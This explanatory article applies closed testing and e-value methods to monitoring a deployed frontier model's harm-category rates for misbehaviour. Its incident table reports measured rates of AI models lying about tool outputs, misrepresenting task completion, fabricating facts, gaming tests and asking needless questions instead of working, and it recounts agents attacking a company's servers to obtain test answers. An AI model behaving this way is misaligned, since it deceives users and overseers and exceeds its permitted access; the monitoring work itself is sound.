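# Closed testing with familywise error control for monitoring many harm categories in a deployed frontier model

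## Harm categories, alarms and the familywise error rate

Closed testing is a statistical method for testing many hypotheses at once while keeping the probability of even one false positive below a fixed limit. Statisticians use it, for example, in clinical trials that test one drug against several outcomes. Monitoring a frontier AI model (one of the most capable models of its time) after its public release poses a similar problem, because the model can fail in many ways. It may help a user plan self-harm, write abuse about an ethnic group, or report the result of a web search that it never ran. A monitor, whether the developer, a regulator or an outside auditor, wants to know when one of these failures has become too common, without raising alarms over random variation.

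### What a monitor counts

A harm category is one tracked kind of misbehaviour or harmful output, and an incident is one occurrence of it. The incident rate is the share of assistant turns, or replies by the model, that contain an incident. These rates are tiny, so it is convenient to quote them per 100,000 turns.

OpenAI has published such rates for ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) mainly forecasts how often an unreleased model will misbehave, but it also measures misbehavior after release to check those forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the researchers sampled about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the last assistant turn of each conversation against 20 categories. The table gives the measured rates per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4 and its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

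| Category | What counts as an incident | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | States as true what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claims to have finished a task it has not finished | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Conceals uncertainty | Passes off uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates or invents the output of a tool | 65.0 | 206.8 |
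| Sexual content | Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | Abuse or threats outside the hate category | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | Abuse of protected groups | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claims real-world experiences | Claims to have lived through or to own physical things | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Emotional reliance | Encourages harmful dependence on the assistant | 12.6 | 32.1 |
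| Confirmation hacking | Asks needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | Helps with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Violence | Disallowed graphic violence | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual minors | Disallowed sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | Helps with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Claims background work | Says it is working in the background when it is not | 16.0 | 8.3 |
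| Mental health | Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | Praises or assists extremist causes | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | Gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Evaluation awareness | Remarks in its reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.2 |

The most common category is almost 150 times as frequent as the rarest. The most common categories are mostly forms of dishonesty, while several of the most serious, such as self-harm and extremism, are among the rarest. A category with a rate of 2.2 per 100,000 turns produces only about 15 incidents in a sample of 700,000, so its weekly count depends heavily on chance.

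These rates measure how often graders flag a turn, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues validated their graders but say that the measurements may be imperfect. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless turn in 20,000 produces 5 "incidents" per 100,000 turns even if the model never misbehaves, which is more than the measured rate for self-harm. The sample also leaves out business customers, traffic from other companies' software, OpenAI's coding product Codex, and any conversation with an attached file.

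### Tolerated rates and two kinds of mistake

To turn a rate into a decision, the monitor needs a line. The tolerated rate of a category is the highest incident rate that the monitor accepts without an alarm. Write $\theta_i$ for the true incident rate of category $i$ and $\tau_i$ for its tolerated rate. The null hypothesis is then

$$H_i:\ \theta_i \le \tau_i ,$$

the claim that the category is within tolerance. An alarm is a rejection of this null hypothesis.

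The monitor can make two kinds of mistake. It raises a false alarm when it flags a category whose rate is within tolerance, and it misses a harm when it fails to flag a category whose rate is above tolerance. False alarms waste engineers' time, may lead to a needless withdrawal of the model, and make people less attentive to the next alarm. Missed harms leave users exposed. Familywise methods put a hard limit only on false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would meet the limit while missing every harm. The limit is therefore useful only alongside a figure for how often the monitor catches real harms.

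The running example has 20 categories, each with a tolerated rate of 5 per 100,000 turns and a harmful rate of 10 per 100,000 that the monitor should detect. The limit on the chance of any false alarm, written $\alpha$ (alpha), is 0.05. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a developer or regulator. A doubling is realistic enough, since five of OpenAI's 20 categories at least doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A single tolerated rate is less realistic, because 17 of the 20 categories already had measured rates above 5 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, and a real monitor would set a separate tolerated rate for each. The example uses the same one for every category to make the arithmetic easier to follow. It also treats each category's rate as constant, although Williams and colleagues found that rates vary from week to week within a single deployment.

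Suppose the monitor samples 100,000 turns and counts the incidents in one category. The expected count is 5 at the tolerated rate and 10 at the harmful rate, and the actual count roughly follows a Poisson distribution if the turns are independent. If the monitor raises an alarm at 10 or more incidents, it does so 3.2% of the time at the tolerated rate and less often at lower rates. Lowering the threshold to 9 would increase the 3.2% to 6.8%, so 10 is the lowest threshold that gives a test at level 5%, meaning a rule whose chance of a false alarm is at most 5% whenever the null hypothesis is true. At the harmful rate, this rule raises an alarm only 54% of the time.

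### Twenty tests at once

Now let the monitor run such a test for all 20 categories. If every category is within tolerance, each test has exactly a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, then the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64 .$$

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate in each category will therefore, more often than not, raise at least one alarm when the model has no problems. The threshold of 10 incidents does slightly better, at 48%, because its false-alarm rate in each category is 3.2%.

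The independence assumption is probably wrong, because the same grader labels every category and one change to the model's instructions may move several rates together. If all 20 tests always agreed, the chance of at least one false alarm would stay at 5%. If no two false alarms ever coincided, it would be 20 times 5%, or 100%. The people monitoring the model rarely know where the true chance lies between these extremes, so a bound that holds under any dependence is very useful.

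The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the hypotheses tested. Tian and Ramdas (2020), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, write $V$ for the number of true null hypotheses that a procedure rejects, which gives

$$\mathrm{FWER} = \Pr(V \ge 1).$$

They have genomics in mind and do not use $V$ to count false alarms about an AI model, but the definition allows it.

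The simplest way to keep the FWER at or below 0.05 is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit equally among the tests, so each of the 20 categories is tested at level 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the FWER is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, whatever the dependence between categories. However, the correction makes the tests miss more harms. With 100,000 turns, it raises the alarm threshold from 10 incidents to 13 and lowers the chance of catching a category at the harmful rate from 54% to 21%. With 700,000 turns, the corrected test catches such a category about 98% of the time, but users may come to harm while those turns are collected and graded. Closed testing is of interest largely because it can keep the same bound on the FWER while missing fewer harms.

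OpenAI's study also has a familywise error budget, but it limits the chance of missing a new kind of misbehaviour, not the chance of false alarms about the 20 categories already on the list. Williams and colleagues wanted to say that GPT-5.4 had brought no new kind of misbehaviour above a certain rate. They assumed that there were at most 10 new kinds, and that their audit would find any kind that occurred at least 10 times in the sample. They then used Bonferroni's method to split a budget of 0.05 into 0.005 for each kind. In 700,000 conversations, a misbehaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 has about a 0.005 chance of occurring fewer than 10 times, so they used that rate as their threshold.

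### Strong and weak control

A procedure has weak control of the FWER if the bound holds when every null hypothesis is true, and strong control if the bound holds no matter which null hypotheses are true.

Monitoring requires strong control because weak control does not limit false alarms once any category exceeds its tolerance. Suppose a procedure adds up the incidents in all 20 categories, tests at the 5% level whether the total is too high, and raises all 20 alarms if it is. When every category is within tolerance, the procedure raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, so it has weak control. If lying about tools rises to 200 incidents per 100,000 turns while the other 19 categories stay at 5, the expected total in 100,000 turns rises from 100 to 295. The test will almost certainly reject, and the procedure will raise 19 false alarms along with the correct one, so its FWER is close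 to 100%.

A deployed model nearly always has a problem in at least one harm category. People then want to know *which* category, but weak control gives no guarantee in that case. From here on, FWER control means strong control.

### Data that keep arriving, and categories that do too

The analysis so far assumes a single test. In practice, turns arrive continuously, and someone might check the counts every week. If the monitor tests one category at level 5% on each week's fresh data, and the category's rate is one at which the test has its full 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm within a year is 93%, before counting the other 19 categories.

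In sequential testing, the data for a hypothesis arrive over time. Tian and Ramdas distinguish this from online testing, in which the hypotheses arrive over time and the tester must decide about each without knowing what will follow. Their example of online testing is the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, a project launched in 2011 to describe 20,000 strains of mice, each with a gene knocked out. New strains bring new hypotheses for years, while scientists act on the results they already have. Each hypothesis arrives with its evidence complete, as one p-value (the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed). The tester does not go back to an old strain to collect more data.

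An AI monitor has both problems. Data on each category, such as self-harm, keep arriving while the model is in use, so each test is sequential. The list of categories also grows. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a monitor that had fixed its list with GPT-5 would not have tested for it. New models add hypotheses too. Williams and colleagues drew on four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in under eight months, and if each has its own 20 null hypotheses, there are 80 in total.

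All of these count towards the same FWER. As Tian and Ramdas point out, the probability of at least one false rejection cannot decrease as tests accumulate, so holding it below $\alpha$ at every moment is the same as holding it below $\alpha$ in the limit. In the running example, the 5% bound applies to the whole life of the monitoring and does not reset each week or with each model.

### Where the counts come from

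A graded sample like OpenAI's is the natural input for this monitoring because it supplies both the incidents and the number of turns graded, but only the developer has the traffic to draw it from. To test what an outsider could do, Williams and colleagues ran the models on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private traffic. WildChat gives a fair idea of which failures are common, but an error that large would hide the doubling that the monitor in the running example is meant to detect.

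Legally required incident reports are another possible source. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its reporting clause, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has.

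The deadlines are short, but the definition is narrow. Both California's statute and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident of certain types that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage;
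- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

On a plain reading, none of OpenAI's 20 categories is reportable in itself. Lying about tools deceives the user rather than the developer, and unsafe advice to one person about suicide falls far short of a catastrophic risk.

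Even a major failure can fall outside the definition. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that about 700 agents took part. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A commentary by the legal research group LawAI concludes that three of the four kinds of incident did not apply and that the fourth was doubtful. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put the California law into practice, lists getting the government sufficient information on serious incidents among the state's remaining tasks.

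An outside monitor would not see the reports anyway, because both states exempt them from public-records requests. The states will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Members of the public can also submit reports, in California through an online portal run by Cal OES, the state's emergency office. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

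Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which draws largely on press coverage, include a wider range of harms, but they don't record how many conversations the reports came from. Ten press reports of a chatbot encouraging self-harm could come from a million conversations or from ten billion, and the number of reports depends as much on journalists' interest as on the model's behavior. A monitor therefore cannot compare such a count with a tolerated rate of 5 per 100,000 turns. That comparison requires the graded sample, which the developer draws, grades and decides whether to share.

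## How closed testing controls false alarms

After the monitor grades its sample, it has one p-value for each harm category. Closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published in 1976, is a rule for turning those p-values into alarms. Confirmatory clinical trials typically require strong control of the FWER, according to *graphMTP* (2026), which presents software for planning such trials. None of the statistical works below discusses AI models, so applying their theory to harm categories extends it.

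The rule works on combinations of categories. For any set $J$ of categories, the intersection hypothesis

$$H_J = \bigcap_{j \in J} H_j$$

is the claim that every category in $J$ is within tolerance. Three categories give seven of these: three single categories, three pairs and one triple. Each intersection has a local test, which has at most a 5% chance of rejecting the intersection when it is true. Closed testing raises an alarm for a category only if the local tests reject every intersection that contains it.

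The extra tests fix the procedure that raised all 20 alarms whenever the total count was too high. If lying about tools rises sharply and the other 19 categories stay at their tolerated rates, the test of the total still rejects. But to raise an alarm about hate, the monitor must now also reject the intersection hypothesis for the 19 unchanged categories. Their expected total is 95, the amount their tolerated rates allow, so a 5% test of that total rejects at most 5% of the time. The chance of any false alarm among the 19 is therefore at most 5%, whereas under the earlier procedure all 19 were almost certain.

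### The proof

The general argument is just as short. Let $T$ be the set of categories that really are within tolerance. If $T$ is empty, no alarm can be false. Otherwise $H_T$ is a true intersection hypothesis, and it contains every category about which a false alarm is possible. Closed testing cannot raise an alarm for any of them unless the local test of $H_T$ rejects. Writing $\phi_T = 1$ for that rejection and $V$ for the number of false alarms,

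$$\Pr(V \ge 1) \le \Pr(\phi_T = 1) \le \alpha .$$

The monitor can run a million local tests, each at the full 5% level, without further correction, because a false alarm can occur only if the test of $H_T$ rejects. As Hemerik (2026) notes in *Multiple Testing*, the proof requires only that this test be valid. But nobody knows which set $T$ is, so in practice every local test has to be valid.

The proof does not require independence between categories because it assumes nothing about how the local tests relate to one another. Dependence matters only within a local test. The Bonferroni test rejects $H_J$ if the smallest p-value in $J$ is at most $\alpha/|J|$, where $|J|$ is the number of categories in $J$, and its error rate is at most $\alpha$ under any dependence.

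Closed testing still needs valid p-values. The Poisson p-values in the running example assume that turns are independent. If one user repeats a harmful request 50 times and the sample includes all 50 replies, the count varies more than the Poisson distribution allows. The p-values are then too small, and closed testing does not correct the error.

### Three categories worked through

Suppose the p-values are 0.01 for lying about tools, 0.02 for hate and 0.04 for self-harm. The table gives the Bonferroni test for each of the seven intersections.

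| Categories in the intersection | Smallest p-value | Limit | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools, hate, self-harm | 0.01 | 0.05/3 ≈ 0.0167 | Rejects |
| Lying about tools, hate | 0.01 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Rejects |
| Lying about tools, self-harm | 0.01 | 0.025 | Rejects |
| Hate, self-harm | 0.02 | 0.025 | Rejects |
| Lying about tools | 0.01 | 0.05 | Rejects |
| Hate | 0.02 | 0.05 | Rejects |
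| Self-harm | 0.04 | 0.05 | Rejects |

All seven tests reject, so the monitor raises three alarms. The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.0167 and would raise only the alarm for lying about tools. If the p-value for hate were 0.03, though, the joint test of hate and self-harm would not reject, because both p-values would be above 0.025. Closed testing would then not allow an alarm for either category, even though both p-values would be below 0.05.

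There is a quicker way to the same answer. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with $\alpha/3$, the second with $\alpha/2$ and the third with $\alpha$, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 all pass. This is Holm's method, published in 1979, which for $m$ categories compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with

$$\frac{\alpha}{m-k+1}.$$

Hemerik proves that Holm's method always raises the same alarms as closed testing with Bonferroni local tests. Suppose Holm's method raises an alarm for the category with the $k$-th smallest p-value. An intersection that contains this category and none with a smaller p-value has at most $m-k+1$ members, so passing Holm's limit is enough to reject it. If an intersection also contains categories with smaller p-values, the one with the smallest has already passed its own stricter limit, which is enough to reject the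 intersection.

Holm's limits can safely rise as alarms accumulate. If the first alarm is correct, one fewer category can produce a false alarm. If the first alarm is false, a familywise error has already occurred, and further false alarms do not add to its probability.

Holm's method never raises fewer alarms than Bonferroni's, but it often raises no more. Hemerik applies both to a regression of house prices in Ames, Iowa, with 279 possible predictors. Bonferroni rejects 36 null hypotheses. Holm's method then raises the p-value limit only from 0.00018 to 0.00021, which allows no further rejections. In the running example, with 100,000 turns, the Bonferroni threshold is 13 incidents in each of 20 categories. Because incidents come in whole numbers, Holm's threshold does not drop to 12 until 11 categories have set off alarms. Someone who expects one or two bad categories would therefore gain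 almost nothing from Holm's method.

### Better local tests, and what they can miss

Larger gains require better local tests. One candidate is the Simes test, which sorts the p-values in a set $J$ and rejects if, for some $i$, the $i$-th smallest is at most $i\alpha/|J|$. With p-values of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.045, Holm's method raises no alarm, because 0.03 is above 0.0167. Closed testing with Simes tests raises all three, because the largest p-value in every intersection is below 0.05. However, the Simes test is not valid under every kind of dependence. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) notes that the underlying inequality holds for independent tests and for some types of dependence. Using the test on 20 categories that share a grader would require justifying the assumption that their p-values meet one of these conditions.

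The monitor can pool the categories in each set $J$ by counting the turns that contain an incident in at least one of them. If all the categories in $J$ are within tolerance, the rate of such turns is at most $5|J|$ per 100,000, however much the categories overlap. Suppose all 20 categories rise from 5 to 7 incidents per 100,000 turns. With 100,000 turns and little overlap, the pooled test of all 20 has about a 97% chance of reaching its rejection threshold of 118 or more turns. If the categories are independent, testing each one separately at the Bonferroni threshold of 13 incidents has only a 42% chance of raising any alarm.

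Pooling does badly when the harm is concentrated in one category. If one category has 14 incidents and each of the other 19 has 5, the total is 109. The pooled test of all 20 does not reject, and since every category belongs to that intersection, closed testing raises no alarm. The Bonferroni version flags the bad category. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2011) calls it a paradox that more powerful tests of combinations do not necessarily give more powerful closed tests. Bonferroni-type local tests tend to be better at finding individual false hypotheses, even though statisticians usually rank them among the least powerful tests of a combination.

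Even when the pooled test rejects, closed testing may not identify which category exceeds its tolerance. Suppose hate and self-harm are the only two categories, each has 9 incidents, and no turn contains both. The pooled count is 18, and the expected count is at most 10 if both categories are within tolerance. The p-value is 0.014 for the pooled count and 0.068 for each category alone. Closed testing therefore rejects the claim that both are within tolerance, but cannot raise an alarm for either one. The bound on false rejections also covers this less specific finding, so the monitor can act on it, for instance by grading more turns in both categories.

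Statisticians call a result dissonant when the procedure rejects an intersection but none of the individual hypotheses in it. A closed procedure is consonant if this can never happen. Closed testing is consonant with Bonferroni local tests but not with Simes tests. It always has the converse property, coherence, which means that if it rejects a hypothesis, it also rejects every intersection that contains it. For example, a monitor using closed testing will never flag self-harm as above tolerance without also rejecting the hypothesis that self-harm and hate are both within tolerance.

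### A million combinations

With $m$ categories there are $2^m - 1$ intersections. Twenty categories give 1,048,575, and each category belongs to 524,288 of them. A computer can run that many simple tests, but four models with 20 categories each give 80 hypotheses and about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ intersections, which is too many to test one by one.

The monitor can skip some tests by starting with the intersection of all categories and testing smaller intersections only when every larger intersection containing them has been rejected. Consonance saves far more work because a consonant closed test needs at most $m$ intersection tests for $m$ categories, as Brannath and Kluge (2026) explain in *Principles in harmony*. Holm's method, for example, needs at most 20 comparisons for 20 categories, instead of about a million.

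Some dissonant tests also have shortcuts. The pooled test has one when no turn falls into two categories, because the counts then add up. Among all intersections of six categories that include self-harm, for example, the hardest to reject combines self-harm with the five other categories that have the fewest incidents. If the test rejects that intersection, it rejects the others too. Self-harm therefore needs only 20 tests, one for each size from 1 to 20, instead of 524,288. *FACT* (2018) develops fast methods for local tests with this kind of symmetry.

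### Every familywise method is a closed test

A monitor might hope to do better with some method other than closed testing. But any method with strong control of the FWER is already a closed test in another form. Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath (2023) give a construction that makes this easy to see in *The Online Closure Principle*. Take any such method and let $d_i = 1$ if it raises an alarm for category $i$, and 0 otherwise. Define the local test of $H_J$ as

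$$\phi_J = \max_{i \in J} d_i ,$$

which rejects whenever the method raises an alarm for any category in $J$. If all of $J$ is within tolerance, any such alarm is false, and the method's own FWER guarantee limits its probability to $\alpha$. So each $\phi_J$ is a valid local test. Closed testing with these local tests raises exactly the original alarms: an alarm for category $i$ makes every intersection containing $i$ reject, and without one the local test of $H_i$ alone fails to reject.

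The result goes back to work by Sonnemann in 1982 and by Sonnemann and Finner in 1988. It means that designing a familywise monitor amounts to choosing its local tests. A poor method remains poor when rewritten as a closed test, so not every closed test is good.

Romano, Shaikh and Wolf (2011) show in *Consonance and the Closure Method in Multiple Testing* that the monitor can restrict itself to consonant tests, and that replacing a dissonant procedure with a consonant one often increases the chance of detecting a false null hypothesis. The example with 9 incidents in each of two categories suggests why. The pooled test uses part of its 5% error allowance on outcomes where the monitor cannot name a category, and a consonant test could use that part on outcomes where it can. The improvement is in naming individual categories, so a monitor that also values warnings about groups may still prefer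 a dissonant test.

Brannath and Kluge describe a related approach, the partitioning principle, which requires the local tests to be valid in fewer situations. In closed testing, the test of "hate and self-harm are within tolerance" must be valid whether or not the other categories are within tolerance, while in partitioning it only has to be valid when every other category is above tolerance. Partitioning is at least as powerful as closed testing with the same hypotheses, and sometimes more powerful. Because partitioning controls the FWER, Fischer and colleagues' construction can also turn its decisions into a closed test.

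### Priorities and parent categories

The methods so far treat all categories alike, but a monitor may care more about missing unsafe help with suicide than about missing calculator hacking. Weighted Bonferroni tests let the monitor give more weight to the categories it cares about most. For each set $J$, the monitor must choose weights $w_i(J)$ that add up to at most 1 before looking at the data. It then rejects $H_J$ if $p_i \le w_i(J)\,\alpha$ for at least one category $i$ in $J$. Hartog and Lei (2026) show in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* that this local test is valid under any dependence, by the same addition of probabilities that justifies the unweighted test.

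Suppose self-harm gets half the weight in the running example and the other 19 categories share the rest equally. At the first step with 100,000 turns, the threshold for self-harm drops from 13 incidents to 11, and the chance of catching it at the harmful rate rises from 21% to 42%. For each of the other categories, the threshold rises to 14 and the chance of catching it falls from 21% to 14%.

Writing down weights for a million intersections by hand is impossible. In 2009, Bretz and colleagues and, independently, Burman and colleagues proposed graphs that generate them. Each hypothesis is a point on the graph with a starting share of $\alpha$. An arrow from $i$ to $j$ has a number $g_{ij}$, the fraction of $i$'s share that passes to $j$ once the monitor has rejected $H_i$. After each rejection the monitor removes the point and updates the remaining shares and arrows:

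$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + w_i g_{ij}, \qquad g_{jk} \leftarrow \frac{g_{jk} + g_{ji}\,g_{ik}}{1 - g_{ji}\,g_{ij}} .$$

The second rule redirects any arrow that ran through the removed point, and sets the arrow to zero if the denominator is zero. For 20 categories, a graph needs at most 20 starting shares and 380 arrows.

*Graphical approaches for multiple comparison procedures* (Bretz, Posch and colleagues, 2011) works through an example of a trial with two doses of a drug, in which a secondary outcome counts only if the same dose has already succeeded on the primary one. The same graph suits a simple harm taxonomy with two parent categories, self-harm and violent wrongdoing, each with a child category for incidents involving users under 18. Each parent starts with half of $\alpha$, and the children start with none. A parent passes its share to its own child, and a child passes its share to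 the other parent. With the p-values from the trial example, the levels change as follows.

| Stage | Self-harm (p = 0.01) | Violent wrongdoing (p = 0.005) | Self-harm, under 18 (p = 0.1) | Violent wrongdoing, under 18 (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| After the alarm for violent wrongdoing | 0.025 | – | 0 | 0.025 |
| After the alarm for self-harm | – | – | 0.025 | 0.025 |

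Both parent categories set off alarms, and neither child category does. The order of the two alarms does not affect the result. The graph represents a full closed test with 15 intersections, but the monitor needs at most four steps because a category's weight never falls when another category leaves the set. Bretz and colleagues explain that this condition ensures consonance.

A parent can also represent the claim that all its children are within tolerance. Seven of OpenAI's 20 categories are forms of dishonesty, from fabricated facts to claims of background work, and a monitor could group them under a dishonesty parent. In Meinshausen's 2008 method for such trees, each parent's significance level is proportional to the number of lowest-level categories under it. The dishonesty parent would get 7/20 of 0.05, or 0.0175. Its test would use the pooled count of turns with any dishonest statement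 and raise an alarm at 49, when at most 35 would be expected with all seven rates within tolerance. If all seven rates rose from 5 to 8 per 100,000, with little overlap, the parent test would detect the increase about 84% of the time. With separate Bonferroni tests and independent categories, the chance of an alarm in at least one of the seven would be about 37%.

Once the parent has set off an alarm, the monitor tests each child at 0.0025, the same level as under Bonferroni. The tree therefore makes a broad rise in dishonesty much easier to detect, but at first does not make it easier to tell which kind is responsible. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* describes ways to raise these levels. The monitor can raise them as it rejects lowest-level categories, much as Holm's method does. If every parent in the tree has two children, the monitor can also double the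 level for each lowest-level child, because when the parent's alarm is correct, at most one of the two can still produce a false alarm.

### A fixed list and finished data

Classical closed testing requires a full list of hypotheses before any decision is made, and a valid test for every intersection of them. *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* (2013) describes the 1976 method as one for a fixed sample size, so the monitor must set the number of turns to grade in advance and test once. If it instead recalculates the p-values every week and acts on the first that is small enough, the local tests exceed their 5% error rate and the proof no longer applies. Versions of closed testing based on e-values, a measure of evidence that can remain valid when the data are tested repeatedly, avoid this problem.

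Adding a category can undo an earlier decision even if the old data stay the same. Suppose the monitor tracks only lying about tools, finds a p-value of 0.04 and raises an alarm. It then adds calculator hacking, which has a p-value of 0.30. The local Bonferroni test of their intersection rejects only if the smaller p-value is at most 0.025, so it does not reject. Closed testing on both categories would therefore not have raised the first alarm, but the developer may already have withdrawn the model because of it. Fischer and colleagues' online closure principle restricts the local tests so that later hypotheses cannot overturn earlier rejections.

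## Watching one harm category continuously

Anyone monitoring a deployed model will want to check the counts as they come in, but with ordinary p-values, each extra check adds to the chance of a false alarm. Suppose one category in the running example is at its tolerated rate of 5 incidents per 100,000 turns. After 100,000 turns, the monitor raises an alarm if it has found 10 or more incidents, which happens 3.2% of the time. If there is no alarm, it grades another 100,000 turns and tests the combined count. A 5% test now requires at least 16 incidents for an alarm, and on its own has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm. The chance of a false alarm in at least one of the two tests is 6.5%, which exceeds the 5% limit.

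Testing accumulating data more often against the same threshold raises the false positive rate. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulates a school trial of a treatment that has no effect. An analyst who tests after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 finds a false effect 37.6% of the time. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which covers online product experiments, notes that this rate can reach 100% if the sample may grow without limit. In its simulations, users who also wait until a sample-size calculator shows they have enough data still have more than twice the intended error rate after 10,000 observations.

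The p-value fails because it accounts for chance variation at only one moment. The gap between the actual and expected number of incidents varies randomly, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of turns. The margin that a 5% test allows grows at the same rate, so if monitoring continues indefinitely, the gap will eventually exceed the margin by chance alone.

One remedy is to fix the schedule of looks in advance and make each test stricter, as group-sequential designs do. This approach suits a clinical trial better than a deployed model, where a news story or a user complaint can prompt an unplanned look.

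### E-values, e-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence against the null hypothesis whose expected value is at most 1 when that hypothesis is true. Under the null hypothesis, an e-value can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would be above 1. In general, it reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) explains that the name is recent, though the mathematics goes back most of a century.

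Continuous monitoring needs a running version. Let the filtration $\mathcal{F}_t$ be the record of everything the monitor knows after turn $t$. A stopping time is a rule that decides from this record alone whether to stop now. A test martingale is a nonnegative process $M_t$ that starts at 1 and, under the null hypothesis, neither rises nor falls on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = M_{t-1}.$$

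If the equals sign becomes "at most", the process is a test supermartingale. An e-process is more general still, because it only has to be an e-value at every stopping time. Ramdas and Wang give an equivalent definition that suits a null hypothesis allowing many possible rates, such as "the rate is at most 5 per 100,000". Under this definition, each of those rates must have a test martingale that the e-process never exceeds.

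Ville's inequality turns an e-process into an alarm:

$$\Pr\left(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha .$$

To see why, suppose the monitor stops the first time $M_t$ reaches 20. The expected value of $M_t$ when monitoring stops is at most 1, and its value is at least 20 whenever it reaches the threshold, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. This bound holds across all looks at the data, planned or not. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) checks this on 1,000 simulated surveys in which respondents choose at random. Under continuous monitoring, conventional p-values give far too many false positives, while the anytime-valid test keeps the false positive rate below 5%.

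A test supermartingale can also be interpreted as the wealth of a sceptic who doubts that the category is within tolerance. The sceptic starts with one dollar and bets on each turn before seeing it. The odds are set so that no strategy makes money on average if the category is within tolerance, so turning one dollar into 20 is strong evidence that the rate is too high.

### The test for one category

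Ramdas and Wang give an e-process for a coin that may land heads too often. Applied to a harm category, which is an extension of their example, it compares how probable the data are at the harmful rate, $q = 10/100{,}000$, and at the tolerated rate, $p = 5/100{,}000$. With $k$ incidents in $n$ turns, this likelihood ratio is

$$M_n = \left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right)^{n-k} \approx 2^k e^{-n/20{,}000}.$$

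Each incident doubles the evidence $M_n$, and each turn without one reduces it by 0.005%. An alarm sounds when $M_n$ reaches 20. This takes at least five incidents, and five are enough only if they all occur within the first 9,400 turns. The table compares the continuous test with a 5% test run only once.

| Turns graded | Expected incidents at the tolerated rate | Expected incidents at the harmful rate | Alarm threshold, single test | Alarm threshold, continuous test |
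|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 50,000 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 200,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 19 |
| 400,000 | 20 | 40 | 29 | 34 |

The null hypothesis also allows rates below 5 per 100,000, so the test has to be valid for those too. If the true rate is $\theta$, each turn multiplies the evidence by an average of

$$1 + \frac{\theta - p}{1 - p},$$

which is 1 at the tolerated rate and less than 1 below it. Ramdas and Wang prove a general version of this for any family of distributions in which larger observations always favour the higher parameter. At exactly 5 per 100,000, the chance that the evidence *ever* reaches 20 is about 4.0%. It is below 5% because the evidence usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. At 4 per 100,000 the chance is only about 0.6%.

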